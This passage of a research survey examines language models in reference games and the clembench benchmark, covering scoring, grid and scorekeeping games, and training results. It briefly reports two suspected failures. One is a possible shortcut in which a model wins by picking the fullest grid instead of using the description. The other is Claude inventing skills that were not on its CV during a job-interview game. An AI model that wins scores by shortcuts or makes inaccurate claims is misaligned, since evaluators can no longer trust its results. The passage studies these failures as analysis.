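Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, had people judge the descriptions instead. They collected 1,485 photographs, each with one object marked by a box. They had people describe the object in speech or writing, and asked vision-language models to describe it so that a listener could identify it. Human listeners saw the photograph without the box and either clicked on the object or reported that several objects or none fitted the description. The listeners also marked the words that helped them.

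| Speaker and instructions | Listeners found the object | Words that didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92% | 9% |
| People, writing | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, standard instructions | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, prompt based on Grice's maxims | 64% | 62% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B, standard instructions | 52% | 93% |

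The last column covers only descriptions that identified the object. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, was the best of those tested. Under the standard instructions its descriptions were long, yet in 24% of cases listeners reported that several objects fitted the description, compared with less than 1% for people's spoken descriptions. Telling it to be brief removed many unhelpful words but also some that listeners needed.

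Listeners found the object from GPT-4o's description 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the photograph, and 48% of the time when there were others. With people's spoken descriptions, they found it 94% and 92% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o could therefore usually recognise and name the object, and its main difficulty was saying what set it apart. Describing one object among others of its kind is much closer to a test of pragmatic reasoning than the grid tasks are, because a good speaker has to consider what else her words could refer to.

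The count of unhelpful words is harder to interpret, because a word that doesn't narrow down the choice can still help a listener find an object faster, for example by naming a bright colour. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) builds on the view that speakers choose words to guide a listener's visual search, and uses listeners' gaze to measure which words help. It still describes models as including unnecessary information and often failing to identify the object, but it cites work from 2025 for this.

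Ma and colleagues also tested which feature speakers prefer to mention when several would identify the target. In 625 computer-drawn images, the target was always smaller, lighter, squarer or further left than a second object, by varying amounts. People mentioned a feature more often as it became more noticeable. The probabilities that three LLaVA models gave to "smaller", "lighter", "left" and "square" changed much less. The models had to choose among four fixed phrases, so the result doesn't show what they would have written freely.

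Automatic scoring would have given different results on the photograph test. A common method counts how many words a description shares with ones that people wrote. CogVLM, a model trained to link phrases to regions of an image, scored at or near the top on most such measures when told to be brief, but human listeners found the object from only 34% of its descriptions. GPT-4o scored much lower than CogVLM on word overlap. Ma and colleagues also tested a model as the listener. It agreed with human listeners about whether a description worked only 69% of the time, and it found the object from 65% of people's spoken descriptions, compared with 92% for human listeners.

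A speaker's task is even harder when the listener sees the scene from a different position. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) tested this with 1,485 generated scenes. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time, and all the models, including GPT-4o, did far worse as both speaker and listener.

### Graded concepts

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game that requires much more world knowledge than games with colours and shapes. The speaker sees a pair of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and a target number between 0 and 100. She gives a clue of a few words, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person gave the clue "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average.

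The study used 100 problems made from 50 pairs of opposites. It recruited 708 people to write clues and guess numbers, and collected 40 guesses for each clue. The score is the distance between the listener's average guess and the target, so lower is better. The study tested models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen3 family, in three ways. With direct prompting, the model answered at once. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasoned step by step in writing. The third method added a Rational Speech Act calculation to either of these.

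As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family usually had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But people's guesses were more spread out than the models' probabilities. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy, while the Rational Speech Act calculation added little. The researchers think this is because the models put nearly all their probability on a few numbers, which left little to reweight. The quality of the alternative clues also made little difference. When models reasoned in writing, they often already compared possible clues, much as the Rational Speech Act listener does.

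The researchers in this study also used different methods to measure models' answers. For direct prompting, they used the models' probabilities for the numbers where these were available, and estimated the probabilities for commercial models from 32 written answers.

The calculation did help speakers. The model wrote 32 clues for a target, then estimated, as a listener, how likely each clue was to lead to that target. A program then chose among the clues, favouring those the model was likely to write and, as a listener, to interpret correctly. The table shows the average distance from the target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people, with three kinds of listener.

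| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B listening | Llama 3 70B listening | People listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3, direct with Rational Speech Act | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3, chain of thought | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3, chain of thought with Rational Speech Act | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Qwen3's own best clues worked better than people's when Qwen3 was the listener, but people's clues were clearly better when the listeners were human. A model may interpret its clues using the same associations that produced them, so testing it as both speaker and listener can overstate its skill as a speaker. The human clues also had an advantage, because the researchers collected six for each problem and kept the one that worked best with human listeners. The bottom row therefore shows good human clues rather than typical ones.

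Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, divide the work of describing objects in a similar way. A language model proposes descriptions of the target and judges which objects each one is true of. An ordinary program then calculates the share of the other objects that each description rules out. If none rules out all of them, the model adds a detail to the best descriptions and the program checks again, up to five times. Across this task and two on interpretation, such systems were accurate and often beat simpler baselines. The language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at making judgments, especially about theoretical or formal properties. Like Ma and colleagues' results, this suggests that models are better at finding suitable words than at checking them against the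 other objects.

### Speaking compared with listening

People who play one-shot games with a few permitted words do better as speakers than as listeners. Models seem to show the opposite pattern, although most of the evidence comes from different models playing different games. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared the roles directly on tasks other than reference games. They tested whether 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could produce an appropriate response and whether they could judge one. In one task, a model had to correct the false assumption in a question such as "How old is the current king of France?", or judge whether someone else's answer had corrected it. Many models were better judges than speakers, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict a correct answer to it.

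Part of the gap in that task may come from the instructions, which spelled out the false assumption for the judges but left the speakers to notice it. Judging whether an answer is appropriate also differs from working out which object a speaker means. Franke and colleagues' text game avoids both problems because people and models take both roles on the same displays, but they tested only models from 2023 or earlier.

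## How does the clembench benchmark score a reference game that a model plays with itself?

The clembench benchmark has a model play a reference game with a copy of itself. It records how often the pair finishes without breaking the format rules and how often the listener is right in those cases. It averages each figure over several games and multiplies the two averages to get one score per model. The score reflects the joint performance of both players, and it doesn't separate following instructions from succeeding at reference.

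### The Game Master

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark with seven games and 250 instances. An instance is one filled-in version of a game, such as a particular word to guess. Besides the reference game, the benchmark includes a drawing game in which one player tells the other how to fill in a grid, the word game Taboo, three versions of Wordle, and a form-filling game that tests whether a model keeps track of what it has told its partner.

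A program called the Game Master runs each game. It takes a prompt template that explains the rules and the required reply format, fills in the details of the instance, and sends the prompt to player A. It then checks A's reply against the rules and, if the reply passes, copies its content into player B's prompt. The players never write to each other directly. In self-play, the same model takes both roles.

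If a reply breaks the rules, the Game Master may prompt the player again; in Wordle, for example, it usually does so twice more. If the player still gives no valid reply, the program stops and records the episode (one play of an instance) as aborted. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that the checks reject even slight variations, but they preferred this to having a program guess what a model meant. They didn't tune the prompts for any model, but they made sure that GPT-3.5 seemed able to follow them, which may have put models that respond differently at a disadvantage.

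### From episodes to the clemscore

For each game, the benchmark reports the percentage of episodes played, meaning not aborted, and a quality score from 0 to 100 for those episodes. In the reference game, an episode earns 100 if player B picks the target and 0 if not, so the quality score is just the percentage of played episodes that the pair won. The overall score is:

clemscore = (average quality score over all games) × (average share of episodes played over all games)

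In 2023, GPT-4 had an average quality score of 61.9 and played 96.1% of its episodes, so its clemscore was 59.5.

A model that never finishes a game has no quality score for it. Claude 1.3, a 2023 model from Anthropic, aborted every episode of the drawing game. This lowered its average share of episodes played to 74.8%, but its average quality score of 49.6 covers only the other six games. Multiplying the two gives its published clemscore of 37.1. If the benchmark had given the drawing game a quality score of 0, the clemscore would have been about 32.

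The quality score can also make a model that rarely finishes its games look better than it is. For a single reference game, multiplying the quality score by the share of episodes finished gives the share of all episodes that the pair won, which is easier to interpret. GPT-3 finished 82.5% of its reference games with a quality score of 36, so it won about 30% of all the games it started.

### An episode of the grid game

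In the reference game, both players see three 5 by 5 grids of characters, where an X marks a filled cell and a box marks an empty one. Player A's prompt labels one grid as the target, and A must write "Expression:" followed by a description of it. Player B sees the description and the same grids in a different order, and must write "Answer:" followed by "first", "second" or "third", which ends the game. Random guessing by player B would be right a third of the time.

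In one instance from 2023, the target was a square frame, with all the edge cells filled and the middle empty. The two distractors were the same frame with two cells missing from each. One had gaps in the middle of its top and bottom edges, and the other had gaps near the top left corner. GPT-4 as player A wrote "Filled as a square frame", and its copy correctly answered "second". GPT-3 described the frame as a diamond, and its copy chose the wrong grid. GPT-3.5 and Claude both wrongly called it a cross, but their copies still chose the right grid.

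To test whether similar grids are harder to tell apart, Chalamalasetti and colleagues drew the target grids by hand and made the distractors by emptying randomly chosen filled cells. They emptied one or two cells in the condition they call "edit distance two" and four in "edit distance four". Claude won 15 of 20 episodes with the more similar grids and 18 of 20 with the others, which they take as evidence that similar grids are harder. But GPT-4 won 15 of 20 in both conditions, and with only 20 episodes per condition the experiment was too small to settle the question.

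The instructions matter as much as the grids. Player A is told to write an expression that "captures the main content" of the target. The prompt labels the other grids as distractors but doesn't mention that another player will have to choose among the grids, and player B's prompt doesn't mention that another player wrote the description. "Filled as a square frame" follows these instructions, but a speaker thinking of a listener might have written "the frame with no gaps".

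### The 2023 results

The table shows the results for the reference game. Chalamalasetti and colleagues give the number of instances as 36 in one place and 40 in another, but the percentages fit 40.

| Player A (describes) | Player B (chooses) | Episodes played | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | Claude 1.3 | 100% | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 100% | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 100% | 57.5 |
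| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 55 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 47.5 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82.5% | 36 |
| OpenAssistant 12B | OpenAssistant 12B | 15% | 33 |
| Luminous, Falcon, Koala or Vicuna | the same model | 0% | none |

GPT-3 won 12 of the 33 episodes it played, and guessing at random would win 11 on average. Its quality score of 36 is therefore no evidence that it could play the game.

The four models at the bottom never produced a pair of replies that the Game Master accepted. On the frame instance, Aleph Alpha's Luminous responded with an apology for being unable to write the expression. Falcon and Koala put a sentence before the word "Expression:", which aborted the episode. The Game Master accepted Vicuna's reply as player A, but as player B Vicuna answered in a full sentence instead of starting with "Answer:". Falcon, Koala and Vicuna also described the frame as "Filled as T", which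 is the example answer in the prompt. They would probably have done badly even with a more lenient Game Master, but the 0% only reflects that they broke the format.

### "Filled as cross"

Claude had the highest score, but it wrote the same description, "Filled as cross", in 72.5% of its episodes. It used only six different descriptions, while GPT-4 used 29 and repeated none more than three times. Chalamalasetti and colleagues conclude that Claude could follow the game's instructions but could not adapt its description to the target.

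Claude's high win rate still needs explaining. It wrote "Filled as cross" in 29 of the 40 episodes, yet lost only seven of the 40. Even if all seven losses were among those 29, its copy chose the right grid in at least 22 of them, compared with about ten expected from random guessing. The description can hardly have guided those choices, because the targets varied.

One likely explanation is that the distractors were made by emptying some of the target's cells. The target is therefore always the fullest grid, and player B could win every time by picking the fullest grid and ignoring the description. "Filled as cross" might encourage this, since it suggests a complete shape. If player B did this, Claude's 82.5 mostly measures how well its copy spotted the most complete of three similar grids. One could test this by giving player B an empty or random description and seeing how far the score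 falls.

### Who earned the score?

Chalamalasetti and colleagues point out that their quality scores generally evaluate the two players together and can't separate their roles. GPT-4 scored 75 when paired with a copy of itself, 57.5 when it interpreted GPT-3.5's descriptions, and 47.5 when GPT-3.5 interpreted GPT-4's. Because each score depends on both players, none of them measures GPT-4's skill at reference alone.

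The mixed pairs' results are also too close to show which role is harder. They won 23 and 19 of 40 episodes, and GPT-3.5 won 22 with its own copy. GPT-4's descriptions didn't help GPT-3.5, and having GPT-4 guess barely made up for GPT-3.5's descriptions. GPT-4 may have been good at interpreting its own descriptions of grids, much as Qwen3 interpreted its own clues better than people did in *On the Same Wavelength?*.

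The mixed pairs were more informative in Taboo. The quality score was 93.6 when GPT-4 gave the clues and GPT-3.5 guessed, and 62.6 with the roles reversed. Both pairs finished about the same share of episodes, so GPT-4 was probably the better clue-giver.

The later paper *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) uses the benchmark's stored transcripts as training data. It splits each two-player transcript into one conversation per player and treats the two roles as different tasks.

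### Later editions

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024) corrected some of the parsing and scoring rules, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It also raised the number of models from nine to 53 and used new instances of every game, which make it harder for a model to do well by having seen the answers in training. The ranking of the 19 models in both runs stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

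Beyer and colleagues also measured human performance for the first time. They played in pairs among themselves, 10 to 15 episodes per game, and avoided games whose instances they had helped to make. They won every episode of the reference game, and their quality score averaged 86.9 across four games. They regard these as expert scores because they all knew the games well.

Native speakers then translated the reference game so that models could play it in nine languages. GPT-4 Turbo had a quality score of 87 in English, 50 in Turkish and 35 in Telugu. In Telugu, it played nearly every episode but did no better than guessing. The rules and the kind of reasoning were the same in every language, so the drop probably comes from the model's weaker command of Turkish and Telugu. Llama 3 8B played every episode in English and none in Turkish.

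Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding*, turned the reference game into a test for vision-language models. Their 390 instances used grids, photographs, computer-drawn scenes, and boards covered in puzzle pieces made of five squares. The quality scores were:

| Model | Episodes played | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 81 |
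| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100% | 75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 47 |
| InternVL2 76B | 100% | 34 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 100% | 15 |
| Phi-3-vision | 18% | 100 |

Phi-3-vision, a small Microsoft model, aborted more than four in five episodes but won all those it finished. Its successor finished every episode but scored well below the 33 expected from guessing, a gap too large to be bad luck over 390 episodes. The large open-weight InternVL2 model scored at chance.

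Hakimov and colleagues intended the game to reward contrastive descriptions, which rule out the other pictures. When they read the transcripts, they found that the GPT-4 models had done well partly by describing the target in so much detail that the description happened to fit no other picture. GPT-4's vision model averaged 27 tokens per description, compared with 14 for Claude and Gemini. The models seldom used phrases like "the one without cars", which only make sense to someone who has looked at the other pictures. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that the game, as they defined it, leans towards testing detailed captioning.

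This strategy failed on the puzzle boards, where the pictures differed only slightly and all the models did badly. That is consistent with the result from Ma and colleagues, whose test found that GPT-4o had trouble with photographs of several similar objects.

The clembench project's website, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, classifies the grid game as a test of linking language to what the player perceives and of forming a model of the situation. The benchmark's designers don't list reasoning about a partner as something the game tests.

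*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 14 text games and 817 instances, alongside a separate set of five games with pictures. The leader at the time was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. On the games that people had played in 2024, its average quality score was 82.2, nearly five points below the human average. The project keeps adding models to its public leaderboard, and by 2026 its archive also held transcripts from a version 3.0. Much stronger models have come out since o3-mini, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how the best models now compare with people.

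### Training on the games

A program can score these games without human judges, so researchers have also used them for training. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven clembench games, including the reference game, and tested it on new instances of those games and on games it hadn't trained on. They compared several methods, including imitation learning, in which the model learned to reproduce transcripts of games that various models had won, and reinforcement learning, in which it played each game eight times with itself, with the quality score as the reward.

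| Llama 3.1 8B | Clemscore, trained games | Clemscore, other games | General knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19 | 25 | 42 |
| After imitation learning | 40 | 23 | 30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 25 | 34 | 42 |

Imitation doubled the score on the trained games but didn't improve it on the others, and it damaged the model's general abilities. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain that carried over to other games. Horst and colleagues argue that such games push models towards language that both players understand, because they can't win otherwise. In self-play, though, only a copy of the same model has to understand the language, so a trained model should also play with partners it hasn't trained with.

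The LM Playschool Challenge made this kind of training a competition. McCallum-Exner (2026) announced it in *Call for Participation*, along with a workshop planned for October 2026 in Budapest. According to LM Playschool, entrants could start from any model and train it however they liked. The organisers then tested the trained model on games from a private version of clembench and compared it with the starting model.

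*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) reports the final results and describes one entry, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B. The table gives clemscores for some of the models and entries.

| Model or entry | Public games | Private set, familiar games | Private set, unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, untrained | 10.7 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Li's entry, from Qwen3.5 2B | 38.9 | 41.2 | 7.9 |
| Best entry from Qwen3.5 2B | 49.6 | 50.8 | 14.6 |
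| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 31.9 | 41.1 | 24.9 |
| Best entry from Qwen3.5 9B | 53.4 | 59.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, untrained | 60.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 |

Most of Li's gain came from finishing more games. On the public games, the share of episodes finished rose from 27% to 79%, while the average quality score rose from 39 to 50. If quality had stayed at 39, the clemscore would still have reached about 31. On unfamiliar games, the trained model finished slightly fewer episodes than the untrained one, and most of the improvement there came from variants of Wordle, the game Li had concentrated on.

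Seven of the 11 entries did worse on unfamiliar games than the models they started from. The four that improved all started from the 2B model, which had the most room to improve, and none reached the untrained 4B model's score of 18.

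## Can a model keep track of what it has told its partner?

In 2023, the strongest language models could usually tell which facts they had already given a partner, but they almost never got through a whole conversation without a mistake. The evidence comes from private/shared, a form-filling game that was one of the original seven in clembench. The model plays, for example, a customer answering a travel agent's questions, and between questions the Game Master privately asks the model what the agent knows so far.

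Tom had to update in this way when Maria walked round the table and saw the blue cup. The game also avoids a difficulty with clembench's reference game, where two copies of a model share one score. In private/shared, a simple program asks the questions, so only one model plays.

### From Lewis to a test

The idea goes back to David Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), which compares conversation to baseball. A baseball game has a score at any point, which includes the runs, outs and strikes. The score determines which plays are possible next, and each play changes it. Lewis argued that a conversation has a score too, and that part of it is what the speakers jointly take for granted. When a customer tells a travel agent that she is leaving from Cologne, that fact joins the score, and the agent can then mention "your train from Cologne" without explanation.

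In *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, Madureira and Schlangen (2022) studied models that hold a conversation about a picture. After every turn, they checked whether the models' internal representations of the dialogue distinguished what both partners knew from what only one knew. The models made this distinction moderately well, but not always consistently from turn to turn. Madureira and Schlangen think the original training task may be part of the reason, because it gave the models little need to establish shared knowledge.

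A chat model can answer questions about its partner, so Chalamalasetti and colleagues asked side questions, or probes, instead of inspecting internal representations. This method also works for commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't examine.

### How the game runs

In the travel version, the prompt describes a trip, such as one from Cologne to Lisbon by overnight bus, in the most comfortable class, at any time next week. Each of these five details is a slot. The prompt also states that the travel agent doesn't know about the trip yet. The model must begin its replies to the agent with "ANSWER:" and its replies to the Game Master's private questions with "ASIDE:".

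Before the agent asks anything, the Game Master asks the model five private questions, or probes, one per slot, such as whether the travel agent knows where the model wants to go. The right answer to all five is "no". The agent then asks for one detail, such as the origin, and the model replies "ANSWER: Cologne". The Game Master repeats the five probes, and the right answer is now "yes" for the origin and "no" for the rest. By the last round, the agent has asked about every slot, so the right answers are all "yes". With n slots there are n + 1 rounds of n probes, so a game with five slots has 30 probes.

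The Game Master asks each probe separately and leaves it out of the conversation the model sees later. The model always sees the main dialogue but never its answers to earlier probes, so it can't copy them, and a wrong answer to one probe can't lead to a wrong answer to another.

The game has five versions, which Chalamalasetti and colleagues call domains, with ten episodes in each:

| Domain | What the model does | Slots | Probes per episode |
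|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | Books a trip | 5 | 30 |
| Job interview | Answers a recruiter's questions about its CV | 5 | 30 |
| Restaurant | Orders a meal from a waiter | 5 | 30 |
| Numbered letters | Gives the number that belongs to each letter from a to j | 10 | 110 |
| Things at places | Gives the object that belongs to each place, such as "left" or "nowhere" | 15 | 240 |

The first three resemble conversations that are probably common in a model's training text, and the last two are artificial. In all five, the questioner asks about the slots in random order, so that knowing how such conversations usually go helps the model less.

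If the model uses the wrong tag when it answers the questioner, the Game Master aborts the episode immediately. But if the Game Master can't read a reply to a probe as "yes" or "no", it asks again with extra instructions. After five failed attempts it records an invalid answer, finishes that round of probes and then aborts.

A model may also reveal something before the agent asks for it. If the agent asks only for the origin and the model replies that it wants to travel from Berlin to Lisbon, the Game Master counts the destination as shared from then on, which seems right.

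The questioner asks for each detail exactly once, so nothing the model says in the main dialogue depends on what the questioner already knows. The model, playing the customer, could forget every earlier answer and still complete the form perfectly. The game therefore tests whether a model can report what its partner knows, but not whether it would use that knowledge to choose its words. Even reporting this requires little memory. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that scorekeeping here amounts to reading the history correctly and identifying what is and isn't there.

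### Cohen's kappa and the quality score

The share of probes a model gets right, its accuracy, is a misleading measure on yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Chalamalasetti and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of probes the model gets right, and pₑ is the share it would get right by chance, given how often it answers "yes" and how often "yes" is correct. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the truth, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

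If a model reveals nothing early, "no" is the right answer to exactly half of the probes in a finished episode. If the model answers "yes" to a share q of the probes, its chance agreement is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for any q. Kappa is then κ = 2p₀ − 1, where p₀ is the share of probes the model gets right, so a model that gets 75% right has a kappa of 0.5.

The quality score combines kappa with slot-filling accuracy s, the share of the questioner's questions that the model answers with the correct value. It is their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 100:

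quality score = 100 × 2sκ / (s + κ)

The scoring program replaces a negative kappa with 0. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers and is 0 if either is 0, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

The table gives the scores of five imaginary players in a domain with five slots.

| Player | Probes right | Kappa | Slots filled correctly | Quality score |
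|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Answers "no" to everything for three rounds, then "yes" to everything | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.60 | 100% | 75 |
| Notices each disclosure one turn late | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0.67 | 100% | 80 |
| Makes no mistakes on the probes but misspells one value | 30 of 30 | 1 | 80% | 89 |
| Makes no mistakes on the probes but gives every value wrongly | 30 of 30 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

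The player who notices late makes one mistake after each of the five answers, because it still treats the newest detail as private. It therefore scores 100 × (n − 1)/n. The same fault lowers the score by 20 points in the travel agency, 10 with the numbered letters and about 7 with the things at places, so a model's scores in different domains are not directly comparable.

The second player tracks no slots, yet it scores 75 using only how far the conversation has got. Madureira and Schlangen had pointed out that a bias towards "private" helps in early turns and a bias towards "shared" helps in late ones. Following their suggestion, Chalamalasetti and colleagues also report accuracy in the middle round, when about half the slots are shared. In that round the second player gets 60% right with five slots and about half right with ten or fifteen. Middle-round accuracy is better evidence of scorekeeping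 than the quality score, although the benchmark's overall score doesn't use it.

The last player's score of 0 is also odd. If a customer tells the agent "Madrid" when the prompt says Lisbon, the agent now has a destination, though the wrong one, so a model that answers "yes" to the probe is right. A player who did this for every slot would track its disclosures perfectly and still score 0. This seems to have made little difference in practice, because the models that finished episodes nearly always filled the slots correctly.

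Slot filling also depends on an exact string match. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that their own list contained the misspelling "zucchinni", so a model that spelled the word correctly was marked wrong. "Playing the piano" was also marked wrong because the list had "playing piano". As the table shows, one such mismatch lowers a perfect player's score by 11 points.

### The 2023 results

| Model | Episodes finished | Quality score | Episodes without any mistake |
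|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 90.8 | 2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 100% | 84.9 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72.8 | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 16% | 14.1 | 0 |
| Luminous, Falcon, Koala, Vicuna, OpenAssistant | 0% | none | 0 |

GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 each scored higher on quality in private/shared than in any of the benchmark's other six games, so by this measure it was one of the easier games for any model that could keep to the format.

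GPT-3.5 scored 72.8, no higher than an imaginary player who only counts turns would score in a five-slot domain. GPT-3.5 was probably doing more than counting turns, since its middle accuracy was 73% in the travel agency, 72% in the restaurant and 80% with the things at places. But its answers were unstable. In one travel episode, its answer about whether the agent knew the destination changed several times.

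GPT-3 is the clearest case of a model that could hold the conversation without keeping track of what it had told its partner. In the numbered letters domain, it finished five of the ten episodes and gave every number correctly, but its answers about what the questioner knew were no better than chance, with a kappa of 0 and a middle accuracy of 52%. Because it followed the format and filled the slots in those five episodes, its low score there reflects poor tracking.

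The kappas of the two best models varied a good deal with the domain:

| Domain | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Job interview | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Restaurant | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Numbered letters | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Things at places | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Claude got only about 68% of the probes right in the job interview, and did much worse on details the recruiter had asked about early than on later ones. It also gave the recruiter wrong answers. When asked about its other skills, it claimed to know English, German and Microsoft Office, none of which was on its CV. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suggest that the job interview may lead models to behave like real applicants, who don't give short answers, instead of following the rules of the game. This is only a guess, since there were just ten episodes per domain.

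### What the models got wrong

When GPT-4 and Claude made mistakes, they usually treated information they had already shared as still private. In one episode, the questioner asked GPT-4 for the number for the letter d, and GPT-4 replied 4333. When the Game Master then asked whether the questioner knew that number, GPT-4 said no. In a travel episode, GPT-4 was late to count the destination, the class and the means of transport as shared with the agent. Claude never counted the date as shared, and it counted the origin and destination as shared too early. The main exception was GPT-4 with the things at places, where it more often treated private information as shared.

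These errors are strange for a task that only requires looking back through a short text. One possible cause is that the prompt still contains the sentence that the travel agent doesn't know about the trip yet. This is true at the start but gradually becomes false, and a model that gives it too much weight would lean towards "private". GPT-4's accuracy was very high in the first round of probes and fell in the next few, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test this by removing the sentence or dating it ("before the conversation, the agent knew nothing").

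The names of the slots also affected accuracy. When the task involved things at places, both models did worst on "there", with 76% accuracy for GPT-4 and 79% for Claude, although Claude got every probe about "top" and "bottom" right. "There" is a confusing name for a place because it usually refers back to another place. Some errors that look like poor scorekeeping may come from difficulty understanding the question.

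### Aborted episodes

Most aborted episodes ended because the model used the wrong tag. Luminous answered "yes" or "no" in the first round but left out the tag, so none of its episodes counted. Falcon, Koala and Vicuna also ignored the instruction to be brief, and often wrote the questioner's next lines. OpenAssistant completed a few rounds in some episodes, with repeated prompting.

Chat models normally talk to one user, but in this game they receive messages from two speakers in the same channel and must use a different tag to answer each. According to Chalamalasetti and colleagues, some games were aborted after plausible answers. Sometimes the model produced the right tag as soon as the Game Master repeated the question with a general request to answer carefully. A person who gave the right answer with the wrong tag would lose these games in the same way.

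Some of the failures had other causes. GPT-3.5 finished only one of its ten episodes with the numbered letters, partly because it wouldn't give definite answers. When asked whether the questioner knew the number for h, it replied that it had no information about this. The information was in the conversation, so this is closer to a scorekeeping failure than a missing tag is, but the benchmark counts both as aborted episodes.

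A model may also write other speakers' lines because of the software that runs it. Bhavsar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?*, ran the same seven games on later models. They report that a widely used copy of Meta's Llama 3 was set to stop at the wrong end marker, so its replies ran on too long and quickly deteriorated. They also found that the overall clembench score of one 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 34 to 39 depending on which service ran it. A five-point difference between two models on this benchmark may therefore come entirely from how they were run.

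### Later runs

The game stayed in use for at least two more years, but the papers that ran it mostly give overall scores or charts. Beyer and colleagues updated it for the 2024 edition. The human scores from that edition don't cover private/shared, so the game still has no human baseline, though some people would surely get bored and make mistakes on 240 nearly identical questions.

The most informative later comparison is *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open-weight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on the game. All eight had averaged above 70% on a separate test of following instructions, but the larger models still did far better at private/shared than the smaller ones, by a much wider margin than on standard question-answering tests. Size doesn't explain all of the variation,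 since Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B performed very differently on this game despite being about equally large and doing about equally well on the question-answering tests. Momentè and colleagues merged the quality score and the share of episodes played into one number, so it is unclear from their results whether the weaker models lost track of what they had said or just broke the format.

In 2025, Horst and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on games including private/shared, which supplied 1,669 of the 7,079 examples for imitation learning, more than any other game. The trained model's higher average on the seven training games may therefore come partly from better scorekeeping, but it could equally come from learning two tags.

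It isn't clear when or why clembench dropped the game, or whether it dropped it completely. In May 2026, the table of games on clembench's project page did not list private/shared, and the page gave no date or reason. The table is weak evidence because it lists only seven text games, while version 2.0 has 14. It also omits Codenames, a word game in the project's archive of transcripts. Schlangen and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that 15 text games were publicly available, one more than version 2.0 uses, and private/shared may be the one that version 2.0 leaves out.

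The amount of computation required is a plausible reason. A full run of private/shared takes 4,400 probes on top of 400 ordinary answers. It was the slowest of the seven games Momentè and colleagues ran with Llama 3.1 8B, taking about 17 minutes compared with about 3 for the reference game. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) discarded transcripts of more than 3,000 tokens and roles with too few examples, and private/shared is not among the nine games it kept, which is a further hint.

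### FANToM

In the private/shared task, the questioner hears everything the model tells it, so the model never has to consider that someone missed something. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests the harder case, in which someone has. The model reads a conversation among several characters, some of whom leave and come back, and must work out what each of them knows. For example, a character who was out of the room while the others discussed a dog's name won't know the name, although the model has read it.

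FANToM has several types of question that require the same reasoning. One question might ask what the absent character believes about the dog, and another might ask which characters could answer a question about its name. Kim and colleagues included these variations to catch models that only appear to have theory of mind. A model that lists the right characters but then says the absent one knows the dog's name has probably not worked out who heard what.

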